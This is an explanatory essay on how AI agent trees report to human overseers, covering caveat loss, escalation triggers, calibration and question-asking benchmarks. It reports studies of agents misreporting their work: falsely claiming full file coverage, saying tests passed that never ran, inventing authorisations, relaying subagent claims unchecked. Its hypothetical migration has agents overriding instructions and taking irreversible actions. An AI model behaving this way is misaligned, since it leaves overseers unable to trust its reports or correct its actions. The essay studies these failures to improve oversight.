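The work people keep for themselves gives some evidence of which decisions matter to them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Anthropic's most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The staff consistently kept high-level and strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. They delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring or low-stakes. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

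This fits the tests about preferences and dependent work, but people also keep tasks for other reasons. One engineer was less likely to use Claude for more exciting tasks. Others may have kept design work because Claude was not yet good at it, and many described the boundary as a "moving target". In Anthropic's internal records of Claude Code, design and planning rose from 1.0% of use in February 2025 to 9.9% in August. These shares do not show how much design work people still did without Claude. The survey was also not anonymous, and respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

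A list of the tasks people keep for themselves will therefore go out of date. It is also little help in working out what they need explained once they hand a task over.

Later studies suggest that experienced users want to be selective, though they differ in how. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and only two preferred management by exception, with check-ins solely when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worries among all 21 were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their understanding of the code (12), neither of which would trigger an alert.

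*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents by writing prompts, approving plans and validating results, instead of reviewing every line. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a tool for viewing a coding agent's steps. People typically used a task overview to find the relevant part, then opened the details. Some cared mainly about the outcome, while others inspected the steps often. That is a reason to let readers open the decisions that fall below the cut-off, even when the report leaves them out.

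### Decisions the agent does not recognise

The main objection to all this is that an agent choosing what matters may not know what it has overlooked. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, met this difficulty with a program that picks short clips of a game-playing agent for people to watch. In each situation s, the agent has an estimate of the future reward it would get from each possible action a, which researchers call a Q-value. The program calculates the importance of the situation as the highest of these estimates minus the lowest:

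I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A situation is unimportant if every action leads to about the same reward. The program kept the five most important situations it found and showed each one with the moves around it.

In an experiment, 40 people watched clips of Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and chose which agent should play for them. Clips selected by importance multiplied the odds of choosing the better agent by about 12 compared with clips from the start of play, and by 2.4 compared with random clips. This is good evidence that selecting by importance can help people judge an agent, although judging how well an agent plays is easier than finding a particular mistake. People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it left out.

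The importance scores came from the agent's own estimates, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise situations that people would consider important. A subagent with only one method for merging records has no second estimate to compare with the first, so it cannot detect that the choice of method matters.

The principal can rely less on the agent to select decisions by setting criteria beforehand. Some criteria need no judgement to apply. For example, an ordinary program can detect a command that deletes a table. A criterion such as "any rule that combines customer records" would have caught the merge rule even though the subagent saw nothing unusual in it. Criteria take little effort and should probably come first, but they cover only the kinds of decision the principal anticipated.

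Reading a random sample of the unreported decisions can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Suppose the agents record 100 such decisions and the principal reads 10 of them. The principal has only a 10% chance of reading any particular decision, but if 10 of the 100 should have been in the report, the chance of finding at least one of those is about 67%. Sampling is therefore better at showing that the selection is unreliable than at catching a single serious mistake. The principal can also combine samples from similar jobs. If 10 decisions from each of six jobs include no wrongful omissions, the true rate of wrongful omissions is probably below 5%, because a 5% rate would have produced at least one in the sample about 95% of the time.

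*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes random sampling as a way to show an agent's typical behaviour. A random sample of the subagent's decisions could therefore miss the merge rule, which may be a rare mistake. The subagent may also never have recorded the rule as a decision. In that case, the principal would do better to sample the results. If 5% of the merges are wrong, a random sample of 30 merged records has about a 79% chance of including at least one bad merge, and two different company names on one record are easy to spot.

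A second agent can also make its own selection. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two game-playing agents by showing people the situations in which the agents would act differently. In the migration, a second agent could receive the same brief and propose a merge rule without seeing the first subagent's. If its rule matched records on tax numbers, the disagreement would reveal an alternative the first subagent had never considered. Amir and Amir likewise propose combining the importance scores of several agents.

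Agreement between the two agents would be weaker evidence, especially if both were copies of the same model and likely to make the same mistakes. Using a different model, or asking the second agent how the rule could fail, should make the check more independent. The second agent should also work from the records where it can, because a false or incomplete report from the first agent would mislead it.

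## How reports pass up the tree and what they lose

Suppose this time the subagent merging duplicate customers does notice a problem. It merges 412 pairs of records that share an e-mail address, then compares their tax numbers. The numbers match in 380 pairs, differ in 9 and are missing in 23. The 9 pairs are probably different customers, and the principal would want to know about them before the next billing run. Three agents write about this result as it passes up the tree.

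| Where | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Subagent's log | Merged 412 pairs. Tax numbers: 380 match, 9 differ, 23 missing. |
| Subagent's report | Merged 412 duplicate pairs. Tax numbers match in most cases, but a few pairs need a second look. |
| Workstream agent's summary | Merged 412 duplicate customers and checked their tax numbers. |
| Orchestrator's report | Removed duplicate customers and verified the records. |

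Each line is a plausible shortening of the one above it. But the principal reads that the agents have verified the records, when the check found nine likely mistakes. The orchestrator cannot correct this from the text it received, which omits the nine pairs.

### The arithmetic of loss

If a caveat has probability p of surviving each summary it reaches, its chance of surviving n summaries is pⁿ. With p = 0.8, it reaches the principal about 51% of the time after three summaries and about 41% after four. For a 90% chance over three summaries, each agent would have to keep about 96.5% of the caveats it receives.

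The 0.8 is invented, and the real rate will vary from caveat to caveat. Agents will probably pass on "nine pairs of customers may get each other's invoices" more often than "a few pairs need a second look", because it contains a number and a consequence. But the rates still multiply across levels, so the final report can leave out many caveats even when each agent is fairly careful.

### Which errors compression favours

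Doubts are probably the first thing dropped from a report. A parent agent reads the report to check whether the job is finished, and a doubt takes extra words without answering that question.

A summary hides a disagreement when its wording fits both sides. Suppose one subagent totals the unpaid balances at €1,204,310 and another at €1,203,000. "About €1.2 million" is true of both, but it hides the €1,310 difference, which was the only sign that one of them had missed an invoice.

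Reports can lose information even when they are all accurate. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) includes a task of judging whether specifications are compatible. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications themselves to a model gave the right answer in all 60. Two of the three models had reported their probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the form of the report. In another task, where the agents' observations were independent given the state of a machine, combining the estimates lost no information. The risk is greatest where pieces of work have to fit together. For example, one subagent might correctly report that it has filed every invoice under the old customer numbers, and another that it has replaced those numbers, but neither report alone would reveal the conflict.

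Reports can also present attempted work as finished. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the user's change had not arrived. The sample contains only errors that a user noticed, so less visible kinds may be more common than it suggests.

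Reports can also drift back towards the original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plan, the log and the final report in 2,327 coding sessions. Reports tended to match the logs when agents had followed their plans, but the further agents had departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plans rather than the logs. The measure is coarse because it compares only types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Still, this drift would matter most to a principal who reads the report partly to learn what changed, since it is greatest when the agent has departed furthest from the plan.

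Agents sometimes add things as well. When an agent runs out of context, it can write a summary of its work and continue from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looked in such summaries for rules that nobody had set. AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2–2.4% of summaries and an invented authorisation in 0.1–1.3%. They read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed some inventions. These rates are low for one agent, but the agents in a tree write many summaries. If each of the 55 agents in the migration wrote one, with a 1% chance of inventing an authorisation, the chance of at least one invented authorisation, such as permission to delete the old invoice table, would be about 42%.

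### From book summaries to agent reports

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that summarised novels by summarising summaries. The researchers wanted people to be able to judge summaries of books they had not read. Their model, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. The system therefore cut each book into sections, summarised each section, joined the summaries and summarised those, repeating this until a single summary remained. Each summary was generally 5 to 10 times shorter than its input, so three rounds would shorten a text by a factor of 125 to 1,000. The researchers trained the model on summaries people had written and on people's choices between pairs of its own summaries.

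The main test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating on the way up the tree. People who judged a single step compared the summary only with the text the model had received, so a summary could be faithful to its input and still be wrong about the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning a dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Summaries could also leave things out entirely, such as resentment that builds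 across many chapters through details too minor for any one chapter's summary.

One advantage of the tree was that a person who doubted a single fact in the final summary could trace it down through the intermediate summaries to the original page.

Later research has mostly confirmed that the writer of a summary should have access to the source. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, report that merging summaries can amplify claims unsupported by the source. With Llama 3.1 models, adding passages from the source, or citations to it, gave better summaries of legal and narrative texts than merging alone. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examined agents that pass on rules they worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and that loss disappeared when agents wrote each summary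 from the original record. These agents handed work to a successor instead of reporting to a parent, but the text passes through repeated summaries in both cases.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tracked one kind of caveat, a marker in a note showing that an authorisation was unverified. One small model summarised the note, another compressed it for storage, and a third decided whether to approve a request. With the marker intact, the deciding models approved almost no risky requests. After both rounds of shortening, they approved between 57% and 81%, depending on the model. The shortening also changed the note's wording and length, so the missing marker may not explain the whole increase. The marker also did not make the models good judges, because with it in place they rejected many safe requests, and one rejected all of them. A caveat therefore has to state what is uncertain and why.

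### How accurately agents report their own work

All of this assumes the first report is accurate, and often it is not. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted in each model's context window. The researchers used the logs to check which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

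Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention that it had missed files. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents missed 58% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32% in runs where they covered every file.

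Smyth and colleagues then ran six of the models with and without subagents, in 1,200 further runs. Requiring subagents increased the share of complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher than without subagents. One possible reason is that an orchestrator accepts its subagents' reports of what they covered without checking them. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

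The researchers designed these jobs to be demanding, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. For ordinary work, Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. If subagents' reports had the same rate, about 18 of the 48 in the migration would contain one. In the separate set of cases that users had challenged, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns. The agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6.

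Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection, so their results are not fully independent. They found that the average final report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Leaving most actions out is reasonable, since a typical session had 59. A more serious problem was that some reports contained claims that no action could have established. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

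An agent that admits some failures is not necessarily more accurate when it claims success. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 tasks that involved operating a computer. The stronger agent solved 290 tasks, and 80.7% of its claims to have finished were right, but it never declared failure. The weaker agent solved 113 tasks and declared failure 142 times, and only 44.9% of its claims to have finished were right. Two agents are too few to establish that more capable models admit fewer failures, and Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability within the Claude or GPT models they compared.

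False reports can also mislead other agents before a person sees them. An agent that wrongly believes another has fixed a problem may skip its own precautions. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-checked ten announcements of fixes that agents had sent one another, and 40% of the claims about code failed the check. The sample is tiny, and in two of the failures the agent may have fixed the right file but given the wrong name for it.

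### Tools that summarise and check logs

If agents' reports are unreliable, software can analyse the logs directly. A single agent's transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, an overview of Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes how the tool summarises, groups and searches such transcripts. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* sets out a procedure in which a model reads each transcript separately to answer a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist. A second step groups the answers, perhaps by cause. The user can inspect the inputs, prompts and outputs of every step.

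The UK's AI Security Institute has similarly analysed transcripts from its own tests. One early analysis covered 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. The institute says this work helps it avoid mistaken claims about what agents can do.

For the billing migration, a useful question would be "Did the agent combine or delete any records, and by what rule?" A model answering directly from the log, rather than from a chain of summaries, could find the merge rule even if the subagent's report omitted it. But someone has to think of the question, and the model's answer can be wrong.

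How often a model is wrong when it checks a report seems to vary a great deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the log supported a report's claims, then judged 99 of those claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of the 99 and the human reader accepted 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues did much better with GPT-6 Astra and a checking procedure based on the types of error they had found. The model caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

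Detailed instructions therefore seem to help, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share their checker's errors. The two studies also used different models and samples, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of a better model. Even the better checker missed about one bad claim in eight, which is too many to rely on it alone when deciding whether to delete a table.

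### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to forbid agents from shortening certain parts of a report. Each subagent would fill in separate fields for its assumptions, departures from instructions, unfinished work and irreversible acts. Agents higher up could add comments but not change the text, and an ordinary program could check that the text was unchanged. In the earlier arithmetic, a caveat could then be lost only in the subagent's own report, so its chance of reaching the principal would rise from 51% to 80%.

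The drawback is length. If each of the 48 subagents wrote one 25-word entry in each of the four fields, the principal would receive 192 entries, or 4,800 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take 20 minutes, a third of the hour available. The orchestrator therefore still has to group identical entries and decide which to put first, using tests of importance like those in the previous section. It can link to the rest instead of deleting them.

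Links from claims to evidence make a report easier to check, provided they lead to the right evidence. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "All clean" after a code checker had printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." A reader who saw that output next to the claim could have told that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming completion state what it checked, under which conditions, where the record is and what remains unverified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that no logged action verified.

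Links are easy to produce because the log already exists, but following them takes the principal's time. An unopened link may also make a false claim look better supported than it is. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether their format improves readers' decisions. They warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, since an agent could then score well by leaving out real progress.

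A separate agent could write the report directly from the logs, with no summaries in between, so by the same arithmetic a caveat would have an 80% chance of surviving. If the principal received both this report and the ordinary one, and the two lost caveats independently, at least one would contain the caveat with probability 1 − 0.488 × 0.2, or about 90%. Assuming independence is optimistic if both writers use the same model. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that training rewards models for appearing to finish, and a separate writer may also tend to make the work look finished.

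Reading logs is also expensive. If each step leaves 500 tokens in the log, the eight subagents in one workstream produce 240,000 tokens over 480 steps. Their eight reports, at 500 tokens each, total only 4,000 tokens, so the separate writer has to read 60 times as much to cover the logs. It could save money by reading in full only the steps that change or delete customer data, but it would then miss problems elsewhere.

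The last remedy is to keep the report short and answer questions on demand. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues tested two ways of answering questions in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026). In the study, 131 participants planned a family's afternoon. The main task had 19 goals, each worth points, and too little time for all of them. A conventional algorithm worked out which goals clashed. One group of 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates. The other 66 could type any question or click on a suggested one, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated between them and the algorithm.

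| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Mean number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. People with the language model asked half as many questions, but one question could trigger several queries, and they averaged about 42 queries per person. They also rated the explanations more helpful. So conversation made explanations easier to get without measurably improving the plans. Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but they may have been more motivated.

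People in a pilot study struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggestions. In the main study, suggestions accounted for 62% of the questions in the language-model group. An orchestrator could likewise suggest "Which merged customers have different tax numbers?" to a principal who would not have thought to ask it.

The accuracy of the model's answers is less certain. It interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but the researchers did not measure whether its summarised answers were correct. The model had an algorithm's exact results to work from, whereas an agent explaining a past choice has only its records and its own account. Research on unfaithful explanations, cited by Smyth and colleagues, shows that an agent's stated reasoning may not be why it acted. The principal would do better to ask what the agent did, which alternatives it recorded and what would happen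 if the rule changed, because the answers can be found in the logs or by running a new test.

### A bad report and a good one

Here is a report that the orchestrator might send at two o'clock on the day of the migration.

> Billing migration progress report
>
> The migration is nearly complete. The agents have moved all customer records to the new system, removed duplicates and verified the results. They have copied the invoices across and confirmed that unpaid balances come to about €1.2 million. Customer numbers now follow the new system's format. All tests pass. Only a few minor items and the routine clean-up of obsolete tables remain, and the system will be ready for tonight's billing run.

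Almost every sentence in the report has some basis in the logs. But the "routine clean-up" was the deletion of the old invoice table, and the "new system's format" means an agent changed customer numbers the principal had asked it to keep. The tests used sample data, and nobody has tried a billing run. A better report on the same work would look like this.

> Billing migration: report at 14:00
>
> Status: The migration is not ready for tonight's billing run. We have moved all customer records and copied 31,204 of 31,260 invoices. Tests pass on sample data, but we have not tried a full billing run. Evidence: invoice count, test output.
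>
> Decision needed before tonight: Should we split the doubtful merged customers? We merged 412 pairs of records that share an e-mail address. Tax numbers match in 380 pairs, differ in 9 and are missing in 23. If the 9 pairs are each two different customers, they will get each other's invoices. Splitting all 32 pairs without matching tax numbers prevents this, but some customers may get two invoices. We recommend splitting them. Evidence: list of the 32 pairs, merge log.
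>
> Decision needed, no deadline: May we delete the old invoice table? Once deleted, it cannot be restored, and 56 invoices exist only there. We will keep it until you answer.
>
> Departure from your instructions: You asked us to keep all customer numbers. The new system rejected 214, so we replaced them. Evidence: list of old and new numbers.
>
> Assumption: 1,108 invoices have no currency listed. We treated them as euros and have not checked this.
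>
> Unfinished: 56 invoices failed to copy in three attempts, and we do not know why. Two agents' totals for unpaid balances differ by €1,310.
>
> Irreversible actions so far: At 11:40 we sent three test invoices to real customers by mistake. Evidence: the messages and their recipients.

The second report takes about a minute longer to read, but the principal can act on it without opening a log. It still depends on what the subagents noticed. If the merging subagent had never compared the tax numbers, the report's only possible warning would have been a listed assumption that each e-mail address belongs to one customer.

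## When an agent should stop and ask

The better of the two progress reports included a question about the old invoice table while it still existed. If a subagent had deleted the table at eleven o'clock, a good report at two would have come too late. An agent about to do something like that needs an escalation trigger, a condition that makes it stop and ask instead of carrying on. Triggers rely on different information, so the cases they miss also differ.

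### Triggers that an ordinary program can check

Fixed rules list actions that need permission, such as deleting a table, e-mailing a customer or spending more than €100. The program that runs the agent's commands holds back any that match the list. Because the agent does not have to recognise the danger, fixed rules are probably the most dependable protection against foreseen dangers. But they check the form of an action, which may not reveal its effect. A rule against deleting tables could miss a subagent that emptied a table row by row or ran a clean-up script containing the deletion. The same rule would stop an agent from removing a temporary table it had made a minute earlier.

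An agent can also run a permitted command on the wrong target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave five set-ups of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode vague instructions for running computer systems, using 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instructions left the target unclear, and cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect. A rule that lets agents delete test data must therefore require a check of which database the command will reach.

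Another simple trigger is a limit on failures, time or money. For example, the agent must escalate after three failed attempts or once it has used its budget. In the migration, such a limit would make the agent report the 56 invoices that failed to copy. It catches agents stuck in a loop, but not wrong actions that succeed on the first try, like the merge rule. An agent that keeps changing its method may also try something nobody approved before it reaches the limit. If each of 48 subagents may try a broken service three times, the tree can make 144 attempts, so the orchestrator also needs a limit for the whole job.

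### Triggers that need judgement

A risk classifier is a separate model that reads a proposed action, usually with some of its context, and estimates whether it is dangerous or outside the job. It might flag emptying a table row by row as equivalent to deleting it. Because dangerous steps are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of the migration's 3,300 steps need the principal's attention, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would raise 9 real alarms and about 66 false ones. At six minutes each, those 75 questions would take 7.5 hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about three false alarms.

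The classifier also misses dangers that aren't evident from its input. Merging records by e-mail address looks harmless if the classifier can't see the customer list. If the classifier runs on the same model as the subagent, it may overlook shared addresses for the same reason the subagent does.

An agent should also escalate when its instructions conflict or when it lacks the authority to choose. This trigger depends on the instructions and the record of permissions. For example, when the new system rejected 214 customer numbers, the agents should have asked before replacing them instead of reporting it afterwards. The trigger misses restrictions that nobody wrote down, and conflicts between two agents' briefs when neither agent can see both.

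Agents seem much worse at noticing missing permission than a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks unclear by wording them ambiguously or leaving them out. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in all. An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

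Some of these agents broke restrictions that nobody had told them about, so the drop doesn't measure disobedience. An agent can usually finish a job without knowing what it was forbidden to do, so nothing forces it to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask could help them complete unfinished work but would not prevent most of the violations.

The last trigger is the agent's uncertainty, which can catch ambiguities that the rules don't cover. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the model's own predictions. The distinction matters because the principal can say whether a duplicate invoice is worse than a misdirected one, but may not know why a file fails to copy. Uncertainty can't catch a problem the agent has never considered, and it needs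 a threshold so that the agent doesn't stop to ask about every doubt.

### How sure an agent should be before acting alone

The usual starting point for that threshold is Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz had built a program that read a person's e-mail and offered to schedule meetings. He compared the expected value of having it act, ask or do nothing, given how likely it was that the person wanted the meeting.

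The simplest version of this comparison has three quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent's choice is right, W the cost of a wrong choice and A the cost of asking. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × W on average, and asking costs A. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × W > A, or equivalently p < 1 − A / W

If asking takes 6 minutes and a wrong guess wastes 120, an agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − 6/120, or 95%. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask, because guessing would waste 12 minutes on average. This assumes that the principal's answer resolves the question and that the 6 minutes include any time the work is stopped.

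The earlier formula for deciding what to show the principal uses the same comparison, so its thresholds for the migration apply here too. A subagent should make a decision without asking only if it is more than 50% sure for the file names, 99.7% for the merge rule and 99.95% for the deletion.

A single confidence threshold for all three would make the agent either ask needlessly about file names or delete things recklessly. Agents probably also can't tell 99.7% confidence from 99.95%, so for actions where a mistake would do the most harm, the calculation reduces to a fixed rule of always asking.

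The formula leaves out that the agent may have a safer option. Suppose a merged pair has an 80% chance of being one customer. Leaving it merged would waste 120 minutes if it is really two customers, and splitting it would waste 20 minutes if it is really one. The average loss is 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes for merging and 0.8 × 20 = 16 minutes for splitting, so splitting is the better choice even though the pair is probably one customer. Asking would avoid the 16-minute loss and take 6 minutes, so it is still worthwhile, though less so than if merging were the only option.

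*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability and finds the action with the best expected result. For each possible question, it generates the answers the user might give, re-estimates the probabilities after each one and calculates how much the expected result would improve. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. The model asks the most valuable question if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

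They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping online. They compared the procedure with alternatives including a fixed number of questions and a confidence threshold, which they tuned separately for each task and cost. Without tuning, the procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The procedure did worse when the penalty for each question was larger. In a game that mixed animals with diagnoses, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using the procedure with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 points, the procedure scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help were presumably too high. Dong and colleagues gave the agents predefined sets of actions and questions. A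 subagent writing a merge rule has no such sets and may leave out the possibility that matters.

### Why a confidence threshold can fail

All these calculations require the agent to be well calibrated. For example, when it claims 95% confidence, it should be right about 95% of the time. An agent that claims 96% confidence but is right only 70% of the time would pass the 95% threshold and act alone. It would lose an average of 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes, when asking would have taken 6.

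Errors of this size are realistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
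| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When the agents made their estimates before starting work, Gemini's averaged 99%. An agent that asked only when such an estimate fell below 95% would hardly ever ask.

Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to correct, because a program can scale down estimates that are always too high to match the agent's past results. But the estimates also have to be higher for successes than for failures, and they barely were. Given one successful and one failed solution at random, GPT's reviewer rated the success higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scaling such estimates down would leave nearly all of them close to the average success rate of 35%, so the agent would ask every time.

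Falling confidence during the work was no better as a signal. Claude's estimates fell in 97% of its runs, by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45% across the models. For GPT, however, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions alike, so it didn't help tell them apart.

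These estimates concern whole tasks, and an agent might judge a single choice more accurately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python exercises. All of the models overestimated their success, but most were better than chance at predicting which exercises they would solve.

Training can also make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched how its attempts turned out. In a simulated household, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the model worse at its tasks. The method needs many attempts with known outcomes, which a simulation can provide but a one-time task, such as a company's billing migration, cannot.

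### Whether models ask when they should

Several benchmarks now remove information from a task and record whether the agent asks for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. The gaps were missing values (such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be), ambiguous requests or contradictory requirements. The agent could call a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool gave the missing information if a question addressed one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

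The researchers counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks, told everything | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, told everything | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

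The scores are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in about 14% of attempts.

Trinh and colleagues also measured whether agents asked too much. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Their main score, Ask-F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, and finds 80% of the gaps scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, Claude scored 57.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%.

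The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and went ahead on wrong assumptions, while Claude sometimes noticed one and submitted its work anyway. In 45% of Claude's failures to follow the user's intentions, its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck. Lowering the threshold for asking would not be enough for such an agent, because it already recognizes the problem and does not act on it. Training may also help. When the researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

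Every task in this benchmark requires questions, so it cannot show whether an agent avoids asking when it has enough information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also includes tasks that agents can complete without asking. The researchers deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see which deletions mattered. Some of the 285 variants were impossible without the missing information, some had varying outcomes, and in others the agents reliably inferred it. A simulated user answered questions about the deleted information.

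On tasks that involved combining software tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but each solved 32 percentage points more of the tasks than it had without questions. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and solved 22 points more. Sonnet asked in 11% and did not improve, though it had solved more of these tasks than GPT-5.2 without questions, so it may have needed less help. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on the programming tasks.

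The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. When the user was waiting to answer questions, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 trials, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and its average progress rose by 16.7 points. It asked less than half as many questions but kept about two-thirds of the benefit, which suggests that it mostly dropped the less useful ones. The result also suggests that a principal can adjust how often an agent asks questions by including a sentence in the brief.

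How often a model asks also depends on the test. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran three of the same models on office tasks drawn from this collection. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When models did ask, it was often too late for the answer to help much. On the wider set of office tasks, Pu and colleagues had recorded 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Sonnet and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash.

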